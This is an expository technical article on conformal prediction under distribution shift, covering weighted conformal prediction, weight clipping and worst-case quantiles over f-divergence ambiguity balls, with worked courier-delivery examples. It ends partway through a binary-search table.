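# Widening conformal prediction sets against distribution shift with f-divergence balls

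## Background: conformal prediction, distribution shift and f-divergences

Conformal prediction turns a predictive model's output into a prediction set, which is a set of outcomes that contains the true one with a probability the user chooses. Vladimir Vovk, Alexander Gammerman and their collaborators developed it from the late 1990s onwards. If a courier firm's model estimates that a delivery will take 30 minutes, the firm can use conformal prediction to announce an interval, say 18 to 42 minutes, and to choose how often such intervals contain the actual time. The technique works with any model, good or bad, and requires no particular shape for the data's distribution.

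Conformal prediction needs future data to behave like the data used to calibrate the prediction sets, and often they do not. In *Robust Validation*, Cauchois, Gupta and colleagues (2020) proposed widening the sets until they keep their coverage for every future distribution within a stated distance of the calibration distribution. They measure that distance with an f-divergence, a type of quantity that statisticians have used since the 1960s to compare probability distributions.

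### Split conformal prediction

The most common form of the technique is split conformal prediction, in which the user splits the labelled examples into two parts. Each example is a pair (X, Y) of an input and an outcome, and 1 − α is the coverage the user wants, for example 0.9. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2024) gives a procedure that can be summarized in four steps.

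1. Fit a model on the first part of the data, and use it to define a nonconformity score s(x, y), a number that is large when outcome y fits the model's prediction at x badly. For a numerical outcome the usual choice is the absolute error of the prediction. For a classifier it can be the estimated probability of label y with a minus sign in front.
2. Compute the score of each of the n examples in the second part, the calibration data.
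3. Take as threshold q the quantile of these n scores at level (1 + 1/n)(1 − α). In practice this means sorting the scores and picking the k-th smallest, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α) rounded up.
4. For a new input x, include in the prediction set every outcome y with s(x, y) ≤ q.

Cauchois and colleagues (2020) mistakenly write α instead of 1 − α in two formulas in their background section. *Robustness and Optimization*, a 2020 tutorial by coauthor Duchi, has the correct level.

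Suppose the courier firm has ten calibration deliveries and wants 80% coverage. The model's errors on them, in minutes and sorted, are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, 6, 8, 9, 12 and 20. Since (n + 1)(1 − α) = 11 × 0.8 = 8.8, k = 9 and the threshold is the ninth error, 12 minutes. A new delivery with an estimate of 30 minutes gets the interval from 18 to 42. For 95% coverage, k would be 11, but there are only ten errors, so the threshold would be infinite and the set would contain every outcome. A finite threshold at that level requires at least 19 calibration examples.

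To prove coverage, let S₁, …, Sₙ be the calibration scores and Sₙ₊₁ the score of the new example with its true outcome. The set contains the true outcome exactly when Sₙ₊₁ ≤ q. Assume that the calibration examples and the new one are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint distribution. Independent draws from one distribution satisfy this. The user fitted the model on other data, so s is a fixed function and the scores are exchangeable too. If ties are broken at random, the rank of Sₙ₊₁ among all n + 1 scores is therefore uniform on 1, …, n + 1.

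Now suppose that the rank is k or lower. At most k − 1 calibration scores come before the new score in the sorted order, so the k-th smallest calibration score, which is q, is at least as large as Sₙ₊₁, and the set covers. This happens with probability k/(n + 1), and k is at least (n + 1)(1 − α), so

P(the set contains Yₙ₊₁) ≥ k/(n + 1) ≥ 1 − α.

If no two scores can tie, the new score exceeds q whenever its rank is above k. Coverage is then exactly k/(n + 1), which exceeds the target by less than 1/(n + 1). For the courier firm, coverage is 9/11, or about 82%. Without the factor 1 + 1/n, q would be the plain 80% quantile of the ten errors, which is the eighth smallest, 9 minutes, and coverage would be only 8/11, or about 73%.

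The coverage guarantee does not depend on the model's accuracy. A poor model has large errors on the calibration data, which make q large and the intervals wide, but the coverage still holds. The proof would fail if we scored the examples on which the model trained. A model usually fits those examples too closely, so their scores are too small and the new score no longer behaves like one of them.

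### What the guarantee leaves open

The guaranteed coverage probability is an average over inputs. Suppose 90% of the firm's deliveries go to city addresses and 10% to the countryside, and the intervals contain the true time for 95% of city deliveries but only 45% of country ones. The overall coverage is 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.90, which meets the firm's target, but the intervals miss the true time for 55% of country deliveries. If there are only a few large groups, the firm could calibrate each one separately. For inputs that vary continuously, Angelopoulos and colleagues show that no general method can ensure useful sets with the right coverage at every input without further assumptions about the distribution.

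The coverage guarantee also involves a second average, over the draw of the calibration data. If one firm's sample happens to contain unusually easy deliveries, its threshold will be too low for as long as it uses that sample. For independent data without ties, and when (n + 1)(1 − α) is a whole number, coverage varies across calibration samples according to a Beta distribution with parameters (1 − α)(n + 1) and α(n + 1). At a target of 90%, its standard deviation is about 3 percentage points for 99 calibration examples and about 1 point for 999. More calibration data reduce this variation but do not fix the problem with the first average.

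### Kinds of distribution shift

Exchangeability fails when the new example and the calibration data come from different distributions. Researchers distinguish several ways this can happen.

Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of the inputs X while the distribution of Y given X stays the same. This happens, for example, if the courier firm wins new customers in the countryside but a trip to any particular address takes as long as before. Conditional shift is a change in the distribution of Y given X, as when road works begin and trips to the same addresses take longer.

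In label shift, the distribution of the outcome Y changes while the distribution of X given Y does not. For example, during flu season a larger share of a doctor's patients have flu, but flu patients have the same symptoms as at any other time of year. A cough is then stronger evidence of flu than in summer, so label shift usually changes the distribution of Y given X too. Label shift is still a separate category because of its simple structure.

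Selective sampling concerns how examples entered the calibration data. For example, a bank wants to predict repayment for everyone who applies for a loan, but has repayment records only for the applicants it lent to. If the bank chose them using only the application form, and the model sees the whole form, the result is a covariate shift. If loan officers also relied on personal impressions that the form doesn't record, and those impressions are related to repayment, then accepted and rejected applicants with identical forms differ in how they repay, so there is a conditional shift as well.

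Suppose the share of country deliveries rises from 10% to 50% and nothing else changes. The threshold and the coverage within each group stay the same, but total coverage falls from 0.90 to 0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.70, even though trips within each group take as long as before. If instead the mix stays the same and road works lower city coverage from 95% to 80%, total coverage is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.45 = 0.765. A shift can also help, since coverage would rise to 95% if all customers were in the city. The firm does not know in advance whether a shift will raise or lower coverage.

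Cauchois and colleagues produced the same effect on real data. They split each of nine regression data sets at random into thirds for training, calibration and testing, fitted a random forest (an average of many decision trees) and calibrated intervals for 95% coverage. They then reweighted the test examples in proportion to exp(a·vᵀ(x − x̄)), where v is the direction in which the inputs vary most, x̄ is their mean, and a, between −0.64 and 0.64, sets the strength of the tilt. This changes only the distribution of X. Over 50 such splits of each data set, coverage often fell below 95% even for small tilts, and sometimes far below. The loss of coverage depends heavily on the data. In Duchi's plots of coverage under such tilts, the vertical axis runs from 0.94 to 1 for a data set on abalone and from 0 to 1 for one on California house prices.

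Distribution shifts also occur without an artificial tilt, even where people try to avoid them. Cauchois and colleagues point to Recht, Roelofs, Schmidt and Shankar, who built new test sets for the image benchmarks CIFAR-10 and ImageNet by following the original instructions. The accuracy of published models fell by 3 to 15% on the new CIFAR-10 test set and by more than 11% on the new ImageNet one.

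When the user knows how the input distribution has changed, reweighting the calibration scores by the likelihood ratio (the density of the test distribution divided by that of the calibration distribution) restores coverage, but often the user does not know. Cauchois and colleagues also doubt that a pure covariate shift is any more plausible in practice than other shifts, especially where unrecorded factors influence the data. They therefore limit the size of the shift without specifying its form, which requires a measure of size.

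### f-divergences

Let P be the calibration distribution and Q the test distribution, and let r be the likelihood ratio of Q to P. If the two distributions are the same, r equals 1 everywhere. An f-divergence measures how far r strays from 1, by averaging a function of it over the calibration distribution:

D_f(Q‖P) = E_P[ f(r) ], for a convex function f with f(1) = 0.

The average of r under P is 1 whenever P gives some probability to everything that can happen under Q. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex function is at least the function of the average, so D_f(Q‖P) ≥ f(1) = 0. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence is D_f with f(t) = t log t, the chi-square divergence uses f(t) = ½(t − 1)², and total variation uses f(t) = ½|t − 1|.

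For example, a coin might be fair under P and come up heads with probability 0.75 under Q. The likelihood ratio of Q to P is then 0.75/0.5 = 1.5 for heads and 0.25/0.5 = 0.5 for tails, and each side has weight ½ in the average under P.

| Divergence | Calculation of D_f(Q‖P) | Value | Value with the coins swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | ½(1.5 log 1.5 + 0.5 log 0.5) | 0.131 | 0.144 |
| Chi-square | ½(½ · 0.5² + ½ · 0.5²) | 0.125 | 0.167 |
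| Total variation | ½(½ · 0.5 + ½ · 0.5) | 0.250 | 0.250 |

(Logarithms are natural. Many texts define chi-square without the factor ½, which doubles its values.)

As the last column shows, KL and chi-square depend on which distribution comes first, so they are not strictly distances. The three scales also don't translate directly into one another, so a shift of "size 0.1" is meaningful only if the divergence is specified. Total variation is the easiest to interpret, because it equals the largest difference between the probabilities that Q and P give to any one event. For the coins, that event is heads, with probabilities of 0.75 and 0.5. If the test distribution is within 0.05 of the calibration distribution in total variation, any event with probability 0.90 under calibration, such as the set containing the true outcome, has probability at least 0.85 at test time. KL and chi-square penalize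 very large likelihood ratios much more heavily than total variation does. They are infinite if Q gives positive probability to an event that has probability zero under P, whereas total variation never exceeds 1.

The ambiguity ball of radius ρ around P is the set of all distributions Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ. For example, the biased coin is inside the KL ball of radius 0.15 around the fair coin but outside the ball of radius 0.1.

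### The data-processing inequality

Inputs may be images with millions of pixels, and a ball of distributions over such objects looks hopeless to work with. A general property of f-divergences, the data-processing inequality, removes the difficulty. Apply any function h to the data, and write h(Q) and h(P) for the distributions of the result. Then

D_f(h(Q)‖h(P)) ≤ D_f(Q‖P).

Processing the data cannot make two distributions easier to tell apart. Suppose a loaded die never shows 1, shows 6 with probability 1/3, and shows each other face with probability 1/6. Its likelihood ratios relative to a fair die are 0, 1, 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the chi-square divergence is ½ × (1 + 1)/6, about 0.167. If we observe only whether the result is even or odd, the probability of even is 2/3 for the loaded die and 1/2 for the fair one, and the divergence falls to about 0.056. If we observe only whether the result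 is 1 or 6, the probability of seeing one of them is 1/3 for both dice, so the divergence is zero.

The reason is that when h lumps several data points together, the likelihood ratio of the lump is the average of its members' ratios, weighted by their probabilities under P. Averaging cancels highs against lows, as it did with the 0 and the 2 of the loaded die, and by Jensen's inequality, f of the average ratio is at most the average of f over the members' ratios. Summing over all lumps gives the result. *Lecture on f divergence and hypothesis testing* gives this proof.

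Split conformal prediction uses a new example only through its score s(X, Y), a single number computed from the data. If the distribution of (X, Y) shifts by at most ρ in f-divergence, so does the distribution of the score, however complex the inputs are. Cauchois and colleagues therefore replace the ball of distributions over inputs and outcomes with a ball of score distributions on the real line. A prediction set that is valid for every score distribution in this ball is valid for every data distribution in the original ball, and also for larger shifts in the data that barely change the scores.

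### Where ambiguity balls come from

The ball comes from robust optimisation, a field that Bertsimas, Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, among others, have built up since the 1990s. In robust optimisation, one chooses a decision that remains acceptable for every value of an uncertain quantity within a given set. Duchi illustrates this with a production plan for two drugs. The nominally optimal plan frequently lost 15 to 20% of its profit when the composition of one raw material varied by 0.5% and that of the other by 2%. A robust plan provably lost no more than 6%.

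Distributionally robust optimisation treats the probability distribution as uncertain. It minimises a model's largest average loss over a set of distributions, rather than its average loss on the training distribution. Ben-Tal and co-authors worked out the case of sets defined by f-divergences in 2013, and Duchi and Namkoong applied it to machine learning.

Researchers in that field have used the ball for two purposes. The first is to protect against sampling error, in which case the radius shrinks like ρ/n as the sample size n grows. Duchi, Glynn and Namkoong showed that the worst-case loss is then close to the average loss plus √(ρ/n) times the standard deviation of the loss. The second is to protect against a real difference between populations, for instance a minority group on which the model does badly, and here the radius stays fixed. Prediction sets meant to withstand distribution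 shift also need a fixed radius, because collecting more calibration data does not make the shift smaller.

Cauchois and colleagues have reservations about robust training because the resulting models are often conservative, appear to lose accuracy, and may still fail under naturally occurring shifts. There are also few tools for checking how these models perform on new data. Their 2020 method therefore leaves the model and its score unchanged. The prediction set is still all y with s(x, y) ≤ t, and only t changes, rising from the ordinary quantile of the scores to the largest value that this quantile takes over the ambiguity ball.

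## Reweighting the calibration data for covariate shift, from 2019

If more of its future deliveries will go to the countryside, the courier firm can give its rural calibration examples more weight when it sets the threshold. In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) showed how to calculate the weights and proved that the resulting sets keep their coverage. Their method is called weighted conformal prediction.

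### The weighted threshold

Under a covariate shift, the distribution of Y given X cancels out of the likelihood ratio, so the ratio depends on the input alone. Call it w(x). An input with w(x) = 2 is twice as common at test time as in the calibration data. For a new input x, calibration example i gets the weight

pᵢ(x) = w(Xᵢ) / [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(x)],

and the new example gets pₙ₊₁(x), which has w(x) in the numerator and the same denominator. The threshold is the (1 − α) quantile of the distribution that puts probability pᵢ(x) on each calibration score Sᵢ and probability pₙ₊₁(x) on infinity. The mass at infinity stands in for the score of the new example, which the user does not know yet. If w is 1 everywhere, all weights equal 1/(n + 1) and the threshold is the k-th smallest score, as in ordinary split conformal prediction. Multiplying w by a constant changes nothing, so the user needs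 to know it only up to scale.

Suppose a third of the firm's calibration deliveries went to the country, and half of its future ones will. Then w is (1/2)/(1/3) = 1.5 for country addresses and (1/2)/(2/3) = 0.75 for city ones, or 2 and 1 after rescaling. The firm has five calibration deliveries. Their weights plus the weight of the new delivery add up to 8 if it goes to the city and 9 if it goes to the country.

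| Error (minutes) | Address | w | Cumulative probability, new city delivery | Cumulative probability, new country delivery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | city | 1 | 0.125 | 0.111 |
| 5 | city | 1 | 0.250 | 0.222 |
| 6 | city | 1 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| 10 | country | 2 | 0.625 | 0.556 |
| 15 | country | 2 | 0.875 | 0.778 |
| ∞ | new delivery | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 |

For 60% coverage, the threshold is 10 minutes for a city delivery and 15 for a country one. Without weights, it would be 10 minutes for both. For 80% coverage, the city threshold is 15 minutes. For a country delivery, the five errors have a total probability of only 0.778, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every outcome.

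### Why coverage holds

If a calibration example z = (x, y) has density p(z), the new example has density p(z)w(x), and the joint density of all n + 1 examples is p(z₁)⋯p(zₙ₊₁) · w(xₙ₊₁). Suppose we see the n + 1 examples without knowing which one is new. The product of the p's is the same whichever it is, so the probability that example i is the new one is w(xᵢ) divided by the sum of all n + 1 values of w. In the exchangeable case this probability is 1/(n + 1) for every example, which is why the rank of the new score was uniform in the earlier proof.

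Given the collection of examples, the new score is therefore a draw from the weighted distribution of the n + 1 scores, so it is at most the (1 − α) quantile of that distribution with probability at least 1 − α. The method uses infinity in place of the new score, but this doesn't change whether the set covers. If the new score lies above the quantile, replacing it with infinity leaves the quantile unchanged. If it lies above the quantile computed with infinity, putting the actual score back also leaves the quantile unchanged. Averaging over all collections gives coverage of at least 1 − α for any score function and any n.

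The weighted method has no matching upper bound on coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction without ties exceeds its target coverage by less than 1/(n + 1), because the cumulative probability rises in steps of that size. With weights, a step can be as large as the largest pᵢ, so Tibshirani and colleagues could not bound the excess without further conditions on w.

### Estimating the weights with a classifier

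Users seldom know w, but they can estimate it if they have a batch of inputs from the test distribution, even without outcomes. The user labels the calibration inputs 0 and the test inputs 1, and trains a classifier to predict the label from x. If p̂(x) is the estimated probability of label 1, then by Bayes' rule the odds p̂(x)/(1 − p̂(x)) estimate w(x) up to a constant factor. An input with p̂(x) = 0.8 gets a weight of 4, and one with p̂(x) = 0.5 gets a weight of 1. Ai and Ren (2024), in *Not all distributional shifts are equal*, split the data so that the classifier never trains on the examples it later weights.

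Tibshirani and colleagues tested this on 1,503 noise measurements from NASA airfoils, with five input variables. In each of 5,000 trials, they fitted a linear regression on a quarter of the data, calibrated on another quarter for 90% coverage, and drew a shifted test set from the remaining half by favouring certain values of two inputs. Ordinary intervals covered 90.2% of unshifted test points but only 82.2% of shifted ones. Coverage on the shifted points was 90.8% with the true weights and 91.0% with weights estimated by either logistic regression or a random forest.

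The test was favourable because there were only five inputs and the artificial shift had exactly the form that logistic regression assumes. The random forest sometimes gave much longer intervals. In about 2% of cases it also estimated the probability of label 1 as exactly 1, which makes the weight infinite, so Tibshirani and colleagues restricted its estimates to between 0.01 and 0.99.

Lei and Candès, in *Conformal Inference of Counterfactuals and Individual Treatment Effects* (2020), studied what happens when the weights are wrong. If ŵ is the estimate, scaled to average 1 over the calibration distribution P, then

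coverage ≥ 1 − α − ½ E_P|ŵ(X) − w(X)|.

The loss term is the total variation distance between the true test distribution and the one implied by ŵ. If the courier firm expects half of its deliveries to go to rural addresses and the share turns out to be 60%, the distance is 0.1, so the guaranteed coverage falls from 90% to 80%.

The actual loss can be much smaller. Lei and Candès showed that if the score comes from estimates of the conditional quantiles of Y given X, coverage is approximately right when either these estimates or the weights are accurate. Good quantile estimates already give about the right coverage at every input, so the mix of inputs hardly matters. Pournaderi (2026), in *Sharp training-conditional coverage for conformal prediction under covariate shift*, found more generally that an error in the weights reduces coverage only to the extent that it correlates with the score.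 But the user cannot measure the loss from the calibration data and ŵ alone, because both would look the same if ŵ were correct.

### When a few weights dominate

Even correct weights have a cost. If most of the weight sits on a few examples, those few determine the threshold. A common rule of thumb for the number of equally weighted examples that would be as informative is the effective sample size,

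n̂ = [w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ)]² / [w(X₁)² + … + w(Xₙ)²].

For the five deliveries in the table, the effective sample size n̂ is 7²/11, or about 4.5. In the airfoil experiment, coverage varied more between trials with weights than without. It varied almost exactly as much as in the weighted trials when ordinary conformal prediction was run on unshifted data with only n̂ calibration examples, so the smaller effective sample explains the extra variation.

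In large samples, n̂/n approaches 1/E_P[w²]. Since w averages 1, E_P[w²] = 1 + E_P[(w − 1)²] = 1 + 2D, where D is the chi-square divergence of the test inputs from the calibration inputs, defined with a factor of ½. Hence n̂ ≈ n/(1 + 2D). If the share of country deliveries rises from 10% in calibration to 50% in testing, w is 5 in the country and 0.56 in the city, D is about 0.89, and n̂ is about 360 for 1,000 calibration deliveries.

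Large weights can also make the sets useless. The threshold is infinite whenever pₙ₊₁(x) exceeds α, which at 90% coverage means w(x) is more than a ninth of the sum of the calibration weights. If some test inputs come from a region where P has zero probability, w is undefined there and the guarantee no longer holds.

*Weight Clipping for Robust Conformal Inference under Unbounded Covariate Shifts* (Wang and Goel, 2026) shows with a simple construction that these problems can occur even when the total variation distance is small. The calibration inputs are uniform on a cube. A test input follows the same distribution with probability 1 − θ and falls in a tiny ball in one corner with probability θ. The total variation distance is at most θ, but w in the ball grows without limit as the ball shrinks. The score is the input's largest coordinate, so points in the ball have the lowest scores.

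Let θ = 0.1, let the ball have probability 1/100,000 under the calibration distribution, and take 1,000 calibration examples with a 90% target. There is a 1% chance that at least one example lands in the ball. One such example has a weight of about 10,000, while all the others together have a weight of about 900, so the threshold drops to that example's very low score and coverage falls to about 10%. (Wang and Goel put the miscoverage at around 80%, but their bound implies about 90%.) The guarantee of Tibshirani and colleagues still holds because it averages over calibration samples. Coverage is about 91% in the other 99% of samples, and the overall average is still 90%. The danger is visible in the second moment of the weights, which is about 1,000 here and gives an effective sample size n/E_P[w²] of about 1.

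Estimating the weights adds another problem. With moderate sample sizes, the ball has at least a 23% chance of containing some test inputs but no calibration inputs. The standard least-squares estimate of w then assigns the ball the largest weight it can.

### Clipping the weights

Wang and Goel's remedy is to cap the weights at some B ≥ 1 and fit the capped ratio min(w, B) directly. Capping removes some probability from the test distribution, namely

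Δ_B = E_P[max(w(X) − B, 0)] = 1 − E_P[min(w(X), B)],

which the user can estimate as 1 minus the average capped weight. The user then makes up for the loss by aiming for coverage of 1 − α + Δ_B plus a small allowance for estimation error. Coverage is then at least 1 − α, provided the true ratio belongs to the class of functions the user fits.

Δ_B is an f-divergence, with f(t) = max(t − B, 0). At B = 1 it equals the total variation distance, and if B is above the largest weight it is zero and the method reduces to ordinary reweighting. The cap therefore determines how much of the shift the weights correct and how much a higher target level compensates for. Suppose the calibration inputs are uniform between 0 and 1 and w(x) = 1/(2√x), which has an infinite second moment. The total variation distance is 0.25, so without weights a 90% target would have to be raised to 115%, which is impossible.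 With weights capped at B, Δ_B is 1/(4B), so a cap of 10 raises the target to only 92.5%, plus the allowance.

Wang and Goel tested the method on photographs from wildlife cameras, calibrating at 20 locations and testing at 20 new ones. They ran 30 trials with a target of 80% coverage. Ordinary conformal prediction fell well short on average. Weighted conformal prediction was close to the target with or without clipping, but clipping made coverage vary less between trials. Coverage dropped significantly when the cap B was 40 or 80. Wang and Goel advise against choosing B by cross-validation because the result can vary a lot between random splits.

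### Coverage for one calibration sample

Training-conditional coverage is the coverage of the threshold computed from one calibration sample. Pournaderi bounds how far it can fall below the target under covariate shift. He assumes that w is known and never exceeds B, and he takes the quantile of the weighted calibration scores alone, without the mass at infinity. Omitting that mass can only lower the threshold, so his bounds on undercoverage also apply to the original method.

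Suppose the threshold undercovers by more than γ. It then lies below a fixed number, the (1 − α − γ) quantile q of the test scores, so the calibration scores below q carry at least 1 − α of the total weight. In other words, the sum of w(Xᵢ) · (1{Sᵢ < q} − (1 − α)) over the calibration data is at least zero, where 1{Sᵢ < q} is 1 if Sᵢ < q and 0 otherwise. But each term has an average of −γ or less. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far a sum of bounded independent terms strays from its mean, gives

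P(undercoverage > γ) ≤ exp(−2nγ²/B²).

This bound depends on the largest weight and is often pessimistic. Pournaderi also proves that, for large enough n, any rule that sets a single threshold will, for some distribution of scores, miss the target by at least a constant times √(E_P[w²] α(1 − α)/n) with probability at least 1/4. This lower bound shrinks like one over the square root of n/E_P[w²], the large-sample effective sample size, which gives the rule of thumb a theoretical basis. It also means that no single-threshold rule can, in general, avoid the larger error that comes with a large chi-square divergence.

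The weighted threshold can do somewhat worse than this rate if high scores coincide with high weights. With 1,000 calibration deliveries and a 90% target, the standard deviation of coverage is about 0.9 percentage points without a shift. If the share of country deliveries rises from 10% to 50%, the standard deviation rises to about 1.6 points when scores are unrelated to the address, and to about 2.1 when all the misses are in the country. It is an open question whether another method could avoid the extra error.

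Large weights do less damage when few test inputs have them. In Pournaderi's main example, a subgroup makes up 0.05% of the calibration data and 1% of the test population. Its members have a weight of about 21, so a bound based on the largest weight effectively divides the calibration sample size by 21. But the second moment of the weights is only 1.2, and at 95% coverage the variance in his sharper bound is a quarter of the worst case. Wang and Goel's ball is much more harmful because it holds 10% of the test population, which equals the permitted error rate.

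### The assumptions behind reweighting

All of these results require the distribution of Y given X to stay the same. If roadworks slow city trips, the distribution of addresses doesn't change, so the classifier detects no difference and the weights stay at 1 while coverage falls. Ai and Ren keep the weights for the inputs and add a divergence ball for changes in the distribution of Y given X.

The ratio w is also hard to obtain when the inputs have many dimensions. Even if the user knows w perfectly, weighting can greatly reduce the effective sample size. Suppose an input has 100 independent, normally distributed coordinates and the mean of each shifts by 0.31 standard deviations. Each coordinate multiplies the second moment of w by about 1.1, for a total of 1.1¹⁰⁰, or roughly 14,000, so 100,000 calibration examples have an effective sample size of about 7. If the score does not depend on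 the coordinates that shifted, ordinary conformal prediction would have kept its coverage, and the weights only add noise.

Tibshirani and colleagues note that if the whole shift comes from a simple variable, the likelihood ratio for that variable is enough to reweight the calibration data. For example, a study might predict life expectancy from thousands of genetic measurements, with the shift coming only from ancestry. This requires that the genetic measurements have the same distribution as before within each ancestry group, and that ancestry affects life expectancy only through them.

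Cauchois and colleagues object to reweighting because likelihood ratios are hard to know in high dimensions. They also doubt, following Michael Jordan, that pure covariate shifts are any more plausible than other shifts.

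## The worst-case quantile over an f-divergence ball, 2020

Reweighting requires the likelihood ratio or a good estimate of it, whereas Cauchois and colleagues' method requires only a divergence f and a radius ρ. It protects against every test distribution in the resulting ambiguity ball. Its central result is that the user can run the ordinary procedure with a higher quantile of the calibration scores, at a level that depends only on f, ρ and the target coverage.

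### The smallest safe threshold

Let P now be the distribution of the calibration scores, and suppose for the moment that the user knows it exactly. If the test score S has distribution Q, a prediction set with threshold t has coverage Q(S ≤ t). A threshold t is safe if this coverage is at least 1 − α for every Q in the ball. Raising t never lowers coverage, but it enlarges the sets, so the user wants the smallest safe t.

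For a single Q, the smallest threshold with enough coverage is the (1 − α) quantile of Q. A threshold that is safe for all of them must be at least as large as each of these quantiles, so the smallest one is

t* = the largest value of Quantile(1 − α; Q) over all Q with D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ.

The worst-case quantile is the largest value the quantile takes over all distributions in the f-divergence ball. A computer cannot search the ball directly, because it contains infinitely many distributions and no finite list of parameters describes them all. Proposition 1 of Cauchois and colleagues reduces the search to a calculation with one unknown number.

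Because of the data-processing inequality, a user who reduces the ball of data distributions to this ball of score distributions loses no protection.

The reduction also doesn't make the threshold larger than necessary. If a score distribution Q in the ball has likelihood ratio r(s) relative to P, then reweighting the original data by r(s(x, y)) gives a data distribution whose scores have distribution Q. Its divergence from the original data distribution is E_P[f(r(S))] = D_f(Q‖P), which is at most ρ. Any threshold that fails for Q therefore also fails for a data distribution within ρ of the original.

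### Reducing the problem to two coins

Fix a threshold t and let β = P(S ≤ t) be its coverage under the calibration distribution. For some Q in the ball, let z = Q(S ≤ t) be its coverage at test time. To find out how far z can fall below β, process the data once more and record only whether S ≤ t. This turns P into a coin that lands on "covered" with probability β, and Q into a coin that does so with probability z. The divergence between the two coins is

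d(z, β) = β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)).

The data-processing inequality applies to this step as well, so d(z, β) ≤ D_f(Q‖P) ≤ ρ.

When the courier firm's share of country deliveries rose from 10% to 50%, a chi-square divergence of about 0.89, coverage fell from 0.90 to 0.70. The chi-square divergence between coins with probabilities 0.90 and 0.70 of landing heads is only 0.22. It is smaller because some country deliveries are covered and some city deliveries are not, so coverage only partly reflects the change in addresses.

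The divergence d(z, β) is zero at z = β and convex in z, so the values of z with d(z, β) ≤ ρ form an interval around β. The worst-case coverage function g gives its lower end:

g(β) = the smallest z in [0, 1] with d(z, β) ≤ ρ.

Every distribution in the ball gives threshold t a coverage of at least g(β).

### The distribution that attains the bound

So far g(β) is only a lower bound, and the true worst case could be milder. To show that it is not, set z = g(β) and construct a distribution Q whose likelihood ratio relative to P takes only two values:

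- z/β for scores up to t,
- (1 − z)/(1 − β) for scores above t.

The scores up to t have probability β under P, so under Q they have probability β · z/β = z, which is the coverage of t under Q. The scores above t have probability 1 − z in the same way, so the probabilities sum to 1 and Q is a valid distribution. Since the likelihood ratio is constant on each side of t, averaging f of the ratio under P gives β f(z/β) + (1 − β) f((1 − z)/(1 − β)), which is d(z, β) and so at most ρ. Q is therefore in the ball, and the worst-case coverage of threshold t is exactly g(β).

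Two values of the ratio are enough because averaging it on each side of t leaves the coverage unchanged and, as in the proof of the data-processing inequality, cannot raise the divergence. Cauchois and colleagues prove the result this way, starting with an arbitrary Q.

In the courier example, a chi-square ball of radius 0.89 allows coverage to fall from 0.90 to 0.50, although the change in addresses lowered it only to 0.70. The worst-case distribution and the change in addresses both have likelihood ratios of 5 and 0.56. But the worst case makes misses five times as common, whereas the change in addresses did this to country deliveries, 45% of which the intervals covered.

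### From worst-case coverage to an inflated level

A threshold t is safe exactly when g(P(S ≤ t)) ≥ 1 − α. To solve this for t, we need to know the shape of g.

The function d is jointly convex in z and β, so the pairs (β, z) with d(z, β) ≤ ρ form a convex region. Since g is the lower edge of that region, it is convex too. Because g is also never negative and g(0) = 0, it may be zero at first, but once it becomes positive it keeps rising. In the chi-square ball of radius 0.05, for example, g is zero for β up to about 0.09, so an event with a calibration probability of 9% can have probability zero at test time.

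The inverse of g is

g⁻¹(τ) = the largest β in [0, 1] with g(β) ≤ τ.

For KL and chi-square, g is also continuous and reaches 1 at β = 1. It follows that g(β) ≥ τ exactly when β ≥ g⁻¹(τ), for any τ between 0 and 1. With τ = 1 − α, a threshold is safe if and only if

P(S ≤ t) ≥ g⁻¹(1 − α).

By definition, the smallest t that satisfies this is the ordinary quantile of P at level g⁻¹(1 − α). This proves Proposition 1:

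worst-case quantile at level 1 − α = Quantile(g⁻¹(1 − α); P).

The definition of g does not involve the distribution P, so the inflated level is the same for delivery times and for medical images, and a user can calculate it before collecting any data. This is because an f-divergence compares probabilities and does not depend on the distances between scores. If the firm recorded its errors in seconds, or squared them, every likelihood ratio would stay the same. In a later revision of their paper, Cauchois and colleagues also treat Wasserstein balls, where the worst-case quantile depends on the sizes of the scores because a Wasserstein distance depends on how far probability moves.

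### Earlier versions in optimisation

The two-coin argument works for any event, and optimisation researchers had used the same result before 2020. They study chance constraints, which require a decision to satisfy some condition, such as a power grid meeting demand, with probability at least 1 − ε. In the robust version, the condition must hold with at least that probability under every distribution in an ambiguity ball.

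Hu and Hong showed in 2013 that a robust chance constraint over a KL ball is equivalent to an ordinary chance constraint with a smaller permitted risk, according to *Data-Driven Chance Constrained Programs over Wasserstein Balls* (2018). For example, with a KL ball of radius 0.05, a permitted risk of 10% becomes an adjusted risk of 3.1%. The review *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) credits Hu and co-authors, and Jiang and Guan, with extending the result to other f-divergences. It also reports that Hu and co-authors had a search procedure for the adjusted risk and a closed form for total variation. *Tutorials on Advanced Optimization Methods* (2020) remarks that the robust problem is then almost no harder than the ordinary one, apart from computing the adjusted risk.

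Cauchois and colleagues apply this principle to the threshold of a prediction set. They also prove how much coverage remains when the user has only a sample of scores instead of the full distribution P. *Conformal Predictive Programming for Chance Constrained Optimization* (2024) brings their result back to optimisation, for cases where calibration data come from a simulator and the real system behaves somewhat differently, and calls it the "Robust Quantile Lemma".

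### Computing the level by binary search

A user who wants g⁻¹(τ) doesn't need to compute g first. The question is how high the calibration coverage β must be so that the worst case is still τ. For β above τ, d(z, β) falls as z rises towards β, so among all z ≤ τ it is smallest at z = τ. Hence

g⁻¹(τ) = the largest β in [τ, 1] with d(τ, β) ≤ ρ.

Since d(τ, β) rises with β on this range, a binary search finds the largest β with d(τ, β) ≤ ρ. The user computes d(τ, β) at the midpoint of the interval, keeps the upper half if the value is at most ρ and the lower half otherwise, and repeats.

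For example, take the KL divergence with τ = 0.90 and ρ = 0.05:

| Interval | Midpoint β | d(0.90, β) | Half to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9000 to 1.0000 | 0.9500 | 0.021 | upper |
| 0.9500 to 1.0000 | 0.9750 | 0.067 | lower |
| 0.9500 to 0.9750 | 0.9625 | 0.038 | upper |
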